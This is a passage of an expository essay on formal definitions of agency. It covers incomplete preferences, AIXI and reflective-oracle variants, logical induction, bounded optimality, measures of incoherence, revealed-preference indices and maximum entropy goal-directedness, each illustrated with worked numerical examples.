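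Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead. The agent ranks x at least as high as y if and only if x has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. Suppose the person choosing a career has two, one that cares mostly about money and one that cares mostly about freedom:

| Option | Money | Freedom | Sum |
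|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Law with an extra $1,000 | 8.1 | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| Philosophy | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Coin toss between law and philosophy | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

The improved law career beats the original on both functions, so the person prefers it. Philosophy is worse than either law career on money and better on freedom, so the person doesn't rank it against them. These are the judgements in steps 1 to 3, and the ranking is still transitive. The person also doesn't rank the coin toss against either of the original careers.

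The last column is a utility function of Aumann's kind. It matches the one comparison this person makes, but it also ranks the improved law career above philosophy, which the person doesn't. As Dubra and colleagues point out, nobody can recover the original preferences from such a function, because it doesn't show which pairs of options the person hasn't ranked. The set of functions does show this, but it predicts less. For a choice between law and philosophy, it implies only that the person might take either.

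Dubra and colleagues proved that if the possible prizes form a compact space, as any finite list of prizes does, such a set exists for a transitive ranking of lotteries exactly when the ranking satisfies independence and continuity. *Independence* means that if the agent ranks p at least as high as q, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions doesn't change that ranking. *Continuity* here means that if each lottery in one converging sequence ranks at least as high as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence ranks at least as high as the limit of the second.

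A definition of agency can't simply replace the single utility function with a set of them, because a rock would then qualify. We can assign a rock a ranking that treats each lottery as equal to itself and compares no two different lotteries. That ranking is transitive and satisfies independence and continuity, and the set of all continuous utility functions represents it. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) show in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* that any ranking that satisfies independence and ranks each lottery at least as high as itself has some form of expected utility representation, even if it is neither complete nor transitive. A definition that allows incomplete preferences therefore also has to specify some comparisons that the system must make.

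### What to ask the definition's author

Anyone who proposes a definition that requires complete preferences should say whether "prefers" means picking or comparing. If it means picking, completeness excludes almost no systems, and the definition can distinguish between systems only through its other axioms, such as transitivity, which researchers can test by checking whether a system's picks are consistent. If it means comparing, completeness is a real requirement, but it gives an odd result, because the flat-hunting program with 50 weights meets it and the person who typed in the weights probably doesn't.

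A critic should hold the author to the second meaning whenever an argument depends on completeness. The usual defence of the axiom is that people always end up choosing something, as they do between the law and philosophy careers. But this supports completeness only in the sense that also applies to a coin-tossing machine. It gives no reason to think that the person has a single utility function that measures how much each career is worth to them. An author who wants to include people can still use a set of utility functions, but then has to specify which comparisons a person must be able to make and a rock can't.

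## Rewriting the definition for limited computation

No program can compute AIXI's actions or coherent credences about arithmetic, so a definition that requires either has to change. One option is to require only that a system get arbitrarily close to the ideal if it runs for long enough. Ordinary programs can meet that requirement, but it allows any behavior for the first million years. Another option is to require the best program that a particular machine can run. A finite machine always has such a program, though finding it may take more computation than the universe can supply.

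### Nearly optimal AIXI

Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable. An ordinary program can't approximate anything harder to compute, and they think an ideal that nobody can approximate is useless for guiding practical research. AIXI meets this standard for every reference machine if it uses the corrected value function and is allowed to take any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

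The margin keeps the agent from switching buttons forever when they are tied. Suppose the margin is 0.1, and the agent keeps its current button until the other leads by more than 0.05. Smaller swings in the estimates no longer cause a switch. If the other button really is worth 0.1 more, the estimates will eventually show it, and the agent will switch permanently.

Computer scientists call the program for such an agent an *anytime algorithm*, because we can stop it at any time and use its current answer. But nearly optimal AIXI is still harder to compute than the environments it considers. This means that none of its hypotheses describes a world containing an agent like itself, and fixing that requires a different kind of oracle.

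### Reflective oracles

Giving the environments a halting oracle doesn't let AIXI model another AIXI, because an agent that reasons about programs with that oracle needs a stronger one, and the same problem recurs at every level. A *reflective oracle* avoids this regress by answering questions about programs that consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each question asks whether a program, given a certain input, produces a certain output with probability above some number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

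The random answers defeat the usual trick of writing a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to print 1, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because the program would always print 1. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program prints 1 with probability exactly ½, the one case where random answers are allowed.

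When a program never prints anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the total is always 1. An agent can find any of these probabilities by asking the oracle questions that each halve the remaining range, and twenty questions are enough to get within a millionth.

The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to construct one. Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved in 2016 that at least one is limit computable. *Reflective AIXI* considers every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. The agent can be computed with the same oracle, so it is no harder to compute than its hypotheses. If two such agents play chess, each has a hypothesis that correctly describes its opponent.

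Game theorists say that players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth* when each player gives some probability to what the others will actually do. This condition is easy to meet with a small set of strategies. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so neither player's beliefs rule out what the other does. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set that includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players use.

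A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that an agent will explore enough, so Wyeth and colleagues use *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were real for a while, then picks again. The paper shows that when limit-computable agents of this kind play any computable game, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response to the others approaches 1, even if they start out not knowing the rules or that there are other players.

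Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency. But they think it is seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. Another problem is that many reflective oracles exist, and the results about games require every player to use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

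Reflective AIXI removes one containment failure because its hypotheses include agents like itself. But an embedded system with limited memory, such as the thermostat that has fewer internal states than its room, still can't store a complete model of its world, whichever oracle it consults.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by working through every possible future, and repeats this after each new percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces *Self-AIXI*, an agent that replaces most of this planning with predictions of its own actions. It has a weighted mixture of policies and another of environments, and uses the policies to predict what it will do later. It then picks the action that looks best, assuming it later acts as predicted.

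In the earlier two-button example, the left button gives a certain reward of ½, while the right button gives 1/3 on average but reveals the environment. Suppose Self-AIXI has three presses remaining and predicts that it will choose each later press by tossing a coin. The later presses are then worth the same whatever it does now, so it presses left. If it instead predicts that it will use what it learns, pressing right first is worth 5/3 in total, so it presses right, as AIXI does.

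The self-predictions improve with practice, because each action is at least as good as the average of what the mixture of policies would have done, and the mixture then learns from that action. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's future rewards and the best achievable under its beliefs about the environment shrinks to 0. The proof requires that the mixture include Self-AIXI's own policy, and that the agent not be much further from optimal after the actions it avoids than after the ones it takes. The second condition can fail in the button example, because an agent that always presses left gets no practice at using what it would have learned by pressing right.

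Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct mixtures that include Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the other condition holds outside some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments.

Self-AIXI also treats its own policy as independent of its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops that assumption. Its agents consider *universes*, each containing the agent's policy and everything the agent interacts with. An agent's own action can therefore be evidence about the rest of the world, including what other agents will do.

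The standard example is a one-off game between two copies of the same program. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the copies' choices are independent, defecting gives a copy more whatever the other does. But a copy that believes there is a 90% chance the other will choose the same as it does expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these numbers, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7.

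*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a preference for simple universes always creates some correlation between the agent's policy and its environment. A universe that contains the same program twice takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different programs, so it gets more weight. Whether an agent should act on such correlations is a long-standing dispute. Causal decision theorists say it shouldn't, because neither copy's choice affects the other's.

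The framework also relies on reflective oracles to ensure that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it is in. So these agents model themselves much better than AIXI does, but they don't need less computation.

### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

A definition that requires logical omniscience can be weakened in the same way. Logical induction, which Wentworth considered useful for designing agents, treats credences as prices in a market. Every sentence has a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true, and each day the system sets a price for each ticket. A credence of 0.6 is a price of 60p. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

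A *trader* is a program that reads the prices and decides which tickets to buy and sell. It is *efficient* if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. We value a trader's tickets under every combination of true and false sentences that the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

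This condition has many consequences. If a price swung between 40p and 60p forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If the prices for "rain" and "no rain" settled at 60p and 50p, a trader could sell both tickets every day and make 10p each time, so the final prices must be coherent.

The criterion also covers claims that nobody has had time to check. Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed around 20p for digits too far along to compute in time. About one digit in ten is a 7, as far as anyone can tell, so a trader who kept selling these tickets would make about 10p on each, on average. Garrabrant and colleagues argue more generally that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic, a trader can use it to make money until the prices reflect the pattern.

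It isn't obvious that any program can satisfy the criterion, since there are infinitely many traders. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that does, which works roughly like this:

1. For any one trader, find prices at which it makes no trades. If a trader buys below 10p and sells above 10p, set the price at 10p. The size of its orders has to change smoothly with the price, because a trader that bought at 10p and sold at the slightest amount more would never be satisfied.
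2. List all the efficient traders and combine their orders into those of a single "supertrader". Include more of them each day, and give each one a budget that limits its losses.
3. Each day, set prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

If one trader's gains grew without limit, the supertrader's gains would too, because the budgets limit how much the other traders can lose. But the supertrader never profits at these prices, so no trader on the list can exploit them.

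The algorithm proves that a program can satisfy the criterion, but it is too slow for anyone to run for long because it finds the prices by brute force. With only ten sentences and prices in whole pennies, there are about 10^20 possible price lists, and the algorithm may have to check each against 1,024 combinations of true and false. Its running time is at least doubly exponential in the complexity of the day's combined order.

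### What a guarantee about the limit leaves open

The criterion allows arbitrarily bad prices on any particular day. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so a system could set nonsensical prices for a million years, then switch to the algorithm's prices and still satisfy the criterion.

No program can always tell when a price has come within a given amount of its final value. A program that could do this would be able to compute the final prices to any precision. But those prices are coherent credences that give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, and no program can compute such credences.

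A guarantee about the limit applies only to a program that runs forever with as much memory as it needs, so it doesn't cover physical systems such as crows or banks. Every embedded system eventually stops, and no record of its behaviour up to then could show that its program would have violated the guarantee had it kept running. To classify real systems, a definition based on a limit also needs a condition on finite times, such as at most 50 bad choices in the first thousand steps.

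### The best program for a given machine

The other rewrite, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), starts from the fact that a machine needs time to compute which action to choose. An agent therefore can't always take the best action immediately, except in trivial environments. The paper also rejects the weaker requirement that an agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking, because a chess program could meet that requirement while taking 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

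One alternative is *bounded optimality*. A program is bounded optimal for a given machine and a given set of environments if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected score in those environments. The score depends on what happens in the environment while the program is running, so computing for too long lowers it.

Suppose a delivery robot has to choose a route and loses 20 points for every second of delay. A full search takes 4 seconds and finds a route worth 100. A rule of thumb takes half a second and finds one worth 70. A third program spends a second working out which of the two methods will score higher, then uses that one.

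| Program | Score on this machine | Score on a machine eight times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 100 − 4 × 20 = 20 | 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 90 |
| Rule of thumb | 70 − 0.5 × 20 = 60 | 70 − 0.0625 × 20 = 68.75 |
| Compare the methods, then use the better one | 70 − 1.5 × 20 = 40 | 100 − 0.625 × 20 = 87.5 |

If these are the only programs the robot can run, the rule of thumb is bounded optimal on the slower machine and the full search is on the faster one. The third program always picks the right method, but it never comes first because comparing the methods takes time. Russell and Subramanian make this point about earlier proposals that an agent should choose the best way to think about each decision. Making that choice also requires thinking, and is often harder than the original decision. Their definition avoids the regress because it compares finished programs, and a program can use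 the rule of thumb without considering the alternatives.

Limits on the machine can also change which behaviour is best. If two players with unlimited computation play the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is for both to defect throughout. Each would defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with little enough memory also have a stable outcome in which they mostly cooperate. Roughly speaking, reasoning back from the last round doesn't work for players that can't count the rounds.

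### Some program always qualifies

A machine with one kilobyte of memory can hold at most 2^8192 different programs, or about 10^2466. Because this number is finite, at least one program has the highest expected score, provided each program has a definite one. The earlier case of an agent that always does better by waiting one more step can't arise, because a program on this machine can't count for ever.

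For every finite machine, some program is boundedly optimal, but familiar agents may not run such programs. Nobody has shown that a person runs the best program that a human brain could run, and it seems very unlikely that anyone does. If a definition of agency requires bounded optimality, people probably don't satisfy it.

The definition can also become trivial. If a rock counts as a machine that can run only one program, that program is the best it can run, so the rock is bounded optimal. A thermostat probably qualifies too, because its one bit of memory allows few alternatives. An author who uses bounded optimality to define an agent therefore has to specify which machines count, as well as the environments and the score.

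### Who does the searching

The rewritten definition moves the impossible search from the agent to the designer and the evaluator. The designer has to find the best program, and an evaluator who wants to confirm that a program qualifies has to rule out all the others. Testing 10^2466 programs one at a time would take at least 10^2466 operations, and the universe has performed at most 10^120.

If the environments include every computable one, the designer's task is also uncomputable. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) combine bounded optimality with a universal mixture of environments. They point out that their definition of the best agent is uncomputable, even though the agent itself is an ordinary program with fixed limits on time and memory. Similarly, the table of AIXI's first actions exists, but no general method can fill it in.

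A designer can sometimes prove that a program is the best one for a restricted class of environments. Russell and Subramanian do this for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also define *asymptotic bounded optimality*, which requires only that a program perform as well as the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

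This weaker property lets us build programs that work when the deadline is unknown. Suppose we have good programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and run them one after another. If someone interrupts after 14 seconds, the programs for 1, 2 and 4 seconds have finished, so we can use the answer from the 4-second program. Once the first program has finished, the deadline of the last finished program is always more than a quarter of the elapsed time, so a machine four times faster is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

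### AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) proposed a computable version of AIXI called *AIXItl*. It considers only programs at most l bits long and allows each one at most t computation time per step. At every step, AIXItl runs all these programs, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

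A bad program could be selected every time by outputting a huge estimate of its expected reward. Before AIXItl starts acting, it therefore searches through all proofs up to some length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. If a program runs out of time on a step, its estimate for that step counts as 0. Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimates are always at least as high as those of any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof.

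The computation per step is of order t × 2^l. If l is 100, then 2^l is about 1.3 × 10^30. Even at one second per program, a single action takes about 4 × 10^22 years, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. A 100-bit program is only as long as a dozen letters of text. The search for proofs takes even more computation because proofs are normally much longer than programs. Checking all proofs of up to 1,000 bits takes on the order of 10^307 operations.

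AIXItl is therefore computable but fails the test on resources. It also isn't bounded optimal in any obvious sense. It is compared with small, fast programs but needs a vastly bigger machine, and nobody has shown that it is the best program for that machine. It may even perform worse than a small program whose actions are excellent but whose estimates are hard to prove. Hutter acknowledges that the approach seems to have "transferred the AI problem just to a different level", though he regards reducing the problem to a question about computation as progress.

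In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues published an approximation of AIXI that ordinary computers could run. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple models that predict the next percept from recent history. It also samples possible futures at random instead of working through all of them, which is why it is called *Monte Carlo AIXI*. The test problems included small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. The agent learned to play most of the small games nearly optimally without knowing the rules in advance. In Pac-Man it learned to collect food and avoid walls, but its play was far from optimal.

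Catt and colleagues later compared an approximation of this type with a similar approximation of Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two. Such programs can learn toy problems, but none satisfies the definition of AIXI, and nobody has shown that any is bounded optimal.

### Agents that their environment computes

Bounded optimality limits the agent's time and memory, but it still runs the agent on a separate machine that nothing in the environment can damage. A real robot stops computing when its battery runs out. Orseau and Ring remove the separation in two steps. They first put the agent's code and memory in the environment, where other things can read or overwrite them. They then have the environment run the code, so the agent gets only as much computation as its surroundings provide.

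No agent can meet the ideal of doing as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks for that agent's code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

After both steps, the only thing left to choose is the initial program π₁, with a length of at most l bits. The best initial program is the one with the highest value V, where

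V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the bits that make up the agent at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment turns the earlier bits into πₜ. The utility function u scores the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. There is no term for the agent's choice of action because the environment's computation now includes it.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. Suppose the designer may set the cells in a 10 × 10 square, and the score is the number of steps for which a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Patterns called gliders may drift in from outside and destroy it. The number of ways to set the square is finite (2^100), so at least one has the highest expected score, provided later steps count for less so that the total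 stays finite. The best one may have to detect and avoid gliders, and it may move out of the square.

Unlike AIXI, this definition places the agent inside the world, and it can always be satisfied on a finite square. But it gives very little guidance. Orseau and Ring say that we have very little insight into ρ, the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. It also leaves open where the agent ends and the environment begins, since the two may merge after the first step.

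### How could such an agent have come about?

Definitions like these pick out the agent that scores highest on some measure. This creates a problem because an embedded agent should be able to reason about where it came from. Suppose the highest-scoring agent asks what process could have produced it. The obvious candidate is a search that scores every possible agent and keeps the best, but that would take more resources than the agent's environment contains. The agent would therefore have good reason to conclude, wrongly, that it almost certainly isn't the highest-scoring one.

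People who find this persuasive usually conclude that we shouldn't try to define an ideal embedded agent. They argue that real agents are messy physical systems that came from messy physical processes, so we should ask which agents are good enough and which realistic processes produce them.

One reply is that the environment could contain a process that searched through all the candidates, since AIXI's definition doesn't limit how much computation the environment can do. Our own universe can do enough for a very small machine. A machine with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible programs, and anyone with a laptop can test a million programs in a simple environment. An agent on the 20-bit machine could reasonably believe that somebody had tested them all.

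Another reply separates the ideal agent from the physical thing that carries out its decisions. A pocket calculator is a physical object that does abstract arithmetic, and a brain can think about π without containing all its digits. Similarly, a messy physical system could work out roughly what the ideal agent would do and act on that, without believing that it is the ideal agent. This seems right, but the definition then applies only to the abstract agent and doesn't identify which physical systems are agents.

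The best candidate can sometimes be found without an exhaustive search, which the objection also overlooks. Takizawa's program solved Othello while visiting a tiny fraction of its positions, and Russell and Subramanian prove that some programs are optimal without running all the alternatives. So an agent can't conclude that it is suboptimal just because exhaustive search was impossible. It still needs some other reason to think it is optimal, since if its program were 100 random bits, the chance of hitting a unique best program would be about 1 in 10^30.

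Orseau and Ring also ask, but don't try to answer, which environments are most likely to have generated a given set of bits that turns out to be an intelligent agent. They consider it a strength of their framework that this question makes sense in it, which it doesn't in the usual framework because the agent exists from the first step.

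## Turning the definition into a matter of degree

Bounded optimality is still a yes-or-no standard, and people probably don't meet it. Another way to weaken an ideal is to measure how far each system falls short of it. A person, a crow and a thermostat can then get different scores even if none of them meets the ideal.

A useful score has to differ between real systems. The share of all logical truths that a system knows would be a poor measure of logical omniscience, because there are infinitely many such truths and a mathematician who knows a million of them would score 0, the same as a rock. A useful score also needs a floor, a known value for completely random behaviour, because finding the cheese half the time is impressive in a maze with a hundred exits but not in one with two. And it mustn't depend on arbitrary units. The umbrella walker's average utility can't serve as a score, because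 the utilities of 10, 5 and 0 could just as well be 100, 50 and 0.

### Credences of 0.6 and 0.6

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in both a sentence A and its negation, not-A. Coherent credences in these two sentences add up to 1. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) defines the incoherence of a list of credences as its distance from the nearest coherent list. If we use straight-line distance, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Each credence is 0.1 away, so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

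We can also add up the movements without squaring them, which gives 0.2. Several coherent pairs are then equally near, since lowering just one credence to 0.4 is also a total movement of 0.2. De Bona and Staffel report that this distance always equals the largest sure loss an opponent can inflict using bets with stakes of at most 1. As with the walker's bets on rain, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would pay £1.20 for a pair of £1 tickets, one on A and one on not-A, and lose 20p whatever happens.

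Without some limit on the bets, an opponent could sell a thousand pairs of tickets and take £200. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, deal with this by dividing the sure loss by the money that one side puts at risk. Here the person risks the £1.20 they paid. The opponent risks 80p, because each winning ticket costs them £1 and they have already received 60p for it. The same two credences therefore have at least five scores:

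| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the nearest coherent pair | 0.1² + 0.1² | 0.02 |
| Largest sure loss, with a stake of up to £1 on each ticket | 1.2 − 1 | 0.2 |
| Sure loss per pound of total stakes | 0.2 ÷ 2 | 0.1 |
| Rate of loss, per pound the person risks | 0.2 ÷ 1.2 | 0.17 |
| Rate of profit, per pound the opponent risks | 0.2 ÷ 0.8 | 0.25 |

The choice between the two measures matters when we compare two people. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek works through credences of 0.2 and 0.2, where the nearest coherent pair is again 0.5 and 0.5. The squared distance is 0.18, nine times as large as for 0.6 and 0.6, but the sure loss per pound of total stakes is 0.3, only three times as large. So it means little to say that one person is "three times as incoherent" as another.

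Two people can be equally incoherent by one measure but not by another. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race. One person gives them credences of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Both lists add up to 1.5, and with £1 tickets the largest sure loss for either person is 50p. But *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) gives a rate of profit of 1/3 against the first person and 3/7 against the second. The opponent does better against the second person by selling tickets on only the first two horses, which brings in £1.30 and costs at most £1, for a sure profit of 30p on 70p at risk.

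This measures a possible loss, since people rarely meet an opponent like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the bets could also guarantee a gain. Someone who sold both tickets at 60p each would make 20p whatever happened.

None of these measures includes a baseline for random credences, but we can calculate one. If someone picks credences in A and not-A at random between 0 and 1, the average sure loss is 1/3. About 36% of such pairs have a sure loss of 0.2 or less. Credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A have a sure loss of 0.2, so they are not much evidence that anyone has thought about A at all.

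The choice of sentences matters even more. If a test covers only rain in Leeds, the price of copper and the next pope, no answer constrains any other, so every list of credences is coherent and every system gets a perfect score. The number of related sentences also affects the total loss. Someone with ten unrelated pairs like the one above can be made to lose £2 for certain with £1 tickets, but their loss per pound of total stakes is still £0.10.

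Evaluators who use these measures must also do some of the computation that the ideal required of the agent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that a computer can find the worst sure loss in time polynomial in the number of sentences and of possible combinations of truth values. But the number of combinations can double with each extra sentence, and calculating the score is at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of checking coherence, because a score of 0 means that the list is coherent.

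Measuring incoherence is harder still for arithmetic. If someone gives a credence of 0.1 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, their distance from coherence is 0.1 if the claim is false and 0.9 if it's true, so the evaluator has to compute the digit. The distance exists for every arithmetical sentence, but no program can compute it for all of them. A credence of 1 in a sentence is at distance 0 if the axioms don't refute it and at distance 1 if they do, and no program can decide which is the case for every sentence. Testers avoid the problem by writing the questions themselves, so they know in advance how the answers should fit together.

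### Two baskets of fruit

Credences are hard to observe, so economists usually test choices. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for £10. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and the same shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for £10.

In the first week the second basket would have cost only £8. The shopper could have bought it and had £2 left for more fruit, so if more fruit is always better, the first basket must be worth more to them than the second. But in the second week the first basket would also have cost £8, so by the same reasoning the second basket must be worth more. No utility function that always values more fruit fits both purchases.

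The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out contradictions like this one, including those that involve a longer chain of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some such utility function explains all of them. Andrews points out that a system whose purchases satisfy the axiom therefore passes every possible test of this kind of rationality on the same data.

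The test still gives only a pass or a fail, so in 1973 Afriat proposed an efficiency index. We count a rejected basket as worse only if it cost no more than a share e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. If e is 0.9, the limit is £9 and both £8 baskets are still strictly cheaper, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, the limit is £8 and neither basket is strictly cheaper than that, so the contradiction disappears and the shopper's index is 0.8.

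Breaking a chain at one point is enough. If the rejected basket had cost £9.50 in one of the weeks, the index would have been 0.95, even with the other week unchanged. The worst chain sets the score for the whole list, so additional purchases can lower the index but never raise it. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) studies an alternative that counts the purchases in the largest set one utility function can explain. The fruit shopper scores one out of two on this measure. If the shopper made 98 more purchases that one utility function could explain together with either of the original two, the score would be 99 out of 100 on the alternative, but still 0.8 on Afriat's index. The alternative is harder to compute, which is one reason most researchers use Afriat's.

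Afriat's index is a ratio of prices, so it doesn't depend on units, but it has no fixed floor. With these two budgets, a contradiction arises only if the shopper spends more than two-thirds of the money on the more expensive fruit in both weeks. A shopper who divides the money at random does that one time in nine, and otherwise gets a perfect score of 1.

The problem gets worse with more goods, because random choices then satisfy the axiom more often. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) simulate random shoppers facing prices that vary about as much as prices in American grocery data. With 10 budgets, more than 90% of the shoppers satisfy the axiom once there are nine goods. With 50 budgets, 95% do once there are 20 goods. This happens because violating the axiom requires spending that leans heavily towards certain goods, and a random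 division of money among many goods is usually fairly even.

Restricting the utility function makes the test harder to pass, as it did for the walker who could value only the final room. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, 99.96% of Crawford and Tian's random shoppers pass, but only 0.5% do if the utility function has to be a sum of six separate parts, one for each group of four goods. Prices also have to vary between budgets for the test to work. If only the amount of money changes, no pattern of spending can produce a contradiction, so every shopper who spends the whole budget scores 1.

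### A perfect shopper with no fixed credences

A system can have a perfect index and still fail to maximise expected utility. Suppose a shopper buys tickets that pay £1 if it rains on some future date and tickets that pay £1 if it stays dry. The forecast doesn't change between the two purchases, and the shopper spends the whole budget both times.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase |
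|---|---|---|---|
| First budget, £2.40 | 60p | 30p | 3 rain, 2 dry |
| Second budget, £4.80 | 30p | 60p | 4 rain, 6 dry |

The second purchase would have cost £4.20 at the first prices, so the shopper couldn't afford it then, and the two choices don't contradict each other in Afriat's sense. But the first time, the shopper bought more rain tickets although they cost twice as much. If each extra pound is worth no more to them than the last, the first purchase makes sense only if they think rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if they think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

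Andrews describes a test for this, based on a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The test multiplies price ratios across purchases like these. Here the product is 2 × 2 = 4, but it should be at most 1. The opening definition requires credences and utilities that work together, so measuring them separately can miss a failure.

### The mouse and the cheese

Afriat's index measures how well some utility function fits a system's choices, but a system that behaves randomly can get a high score by luck. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that gives random behaviour the minimum score of 0. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

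Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is at the left end or the right end with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. To find out how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose a candidate goal, such as a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent mice that pursue the cheese with every degree of competence and have no other habits.
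3. Pick the one that best predicts what the real mouse does. The measure of prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves.
4. Subtract the result for a policy that tosses a coin.

MacDermott and colleagues call the difference *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, where entropy is a measure of randomness. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor is a policy that does the same. With natural logarithms, that policy's average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The coin's average is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

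Step 2 makes the units of utility irrelevant by considering every level of competence. A simpler method would turn the utilities directly into probabilities with a standard formula. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the formula gives an 88% chance of success if the utilities are 1 and −1, and 98% if they are 2 and −2, so doubling the numbers would make the same mouse look more goal-directed.

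The score is at least 0, and its maximum is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A mouse that makes ten choices between two options can score up to about 6.9. Scores are therefore comparable only between problems of the same size, unless we divide them by the maximum. A rock has only one option, so it always scores 0 (the logarithm of 1), which is an improvement on the definition that counted a rock as maximising utility by lying still.

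The thermostat is a harder case for the measure. If it always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it's warm, and no other policy keeps the room as comfortable, it gets the maximum score for that goal. That score is higher than that of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time and equal to that of the mouse that never misses. So the measure separates a thermostat from a rock but doesn't rank it below an animal.

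A system that always fails scores as highly as one that always succeeds. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than random.

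### Which goals to allow

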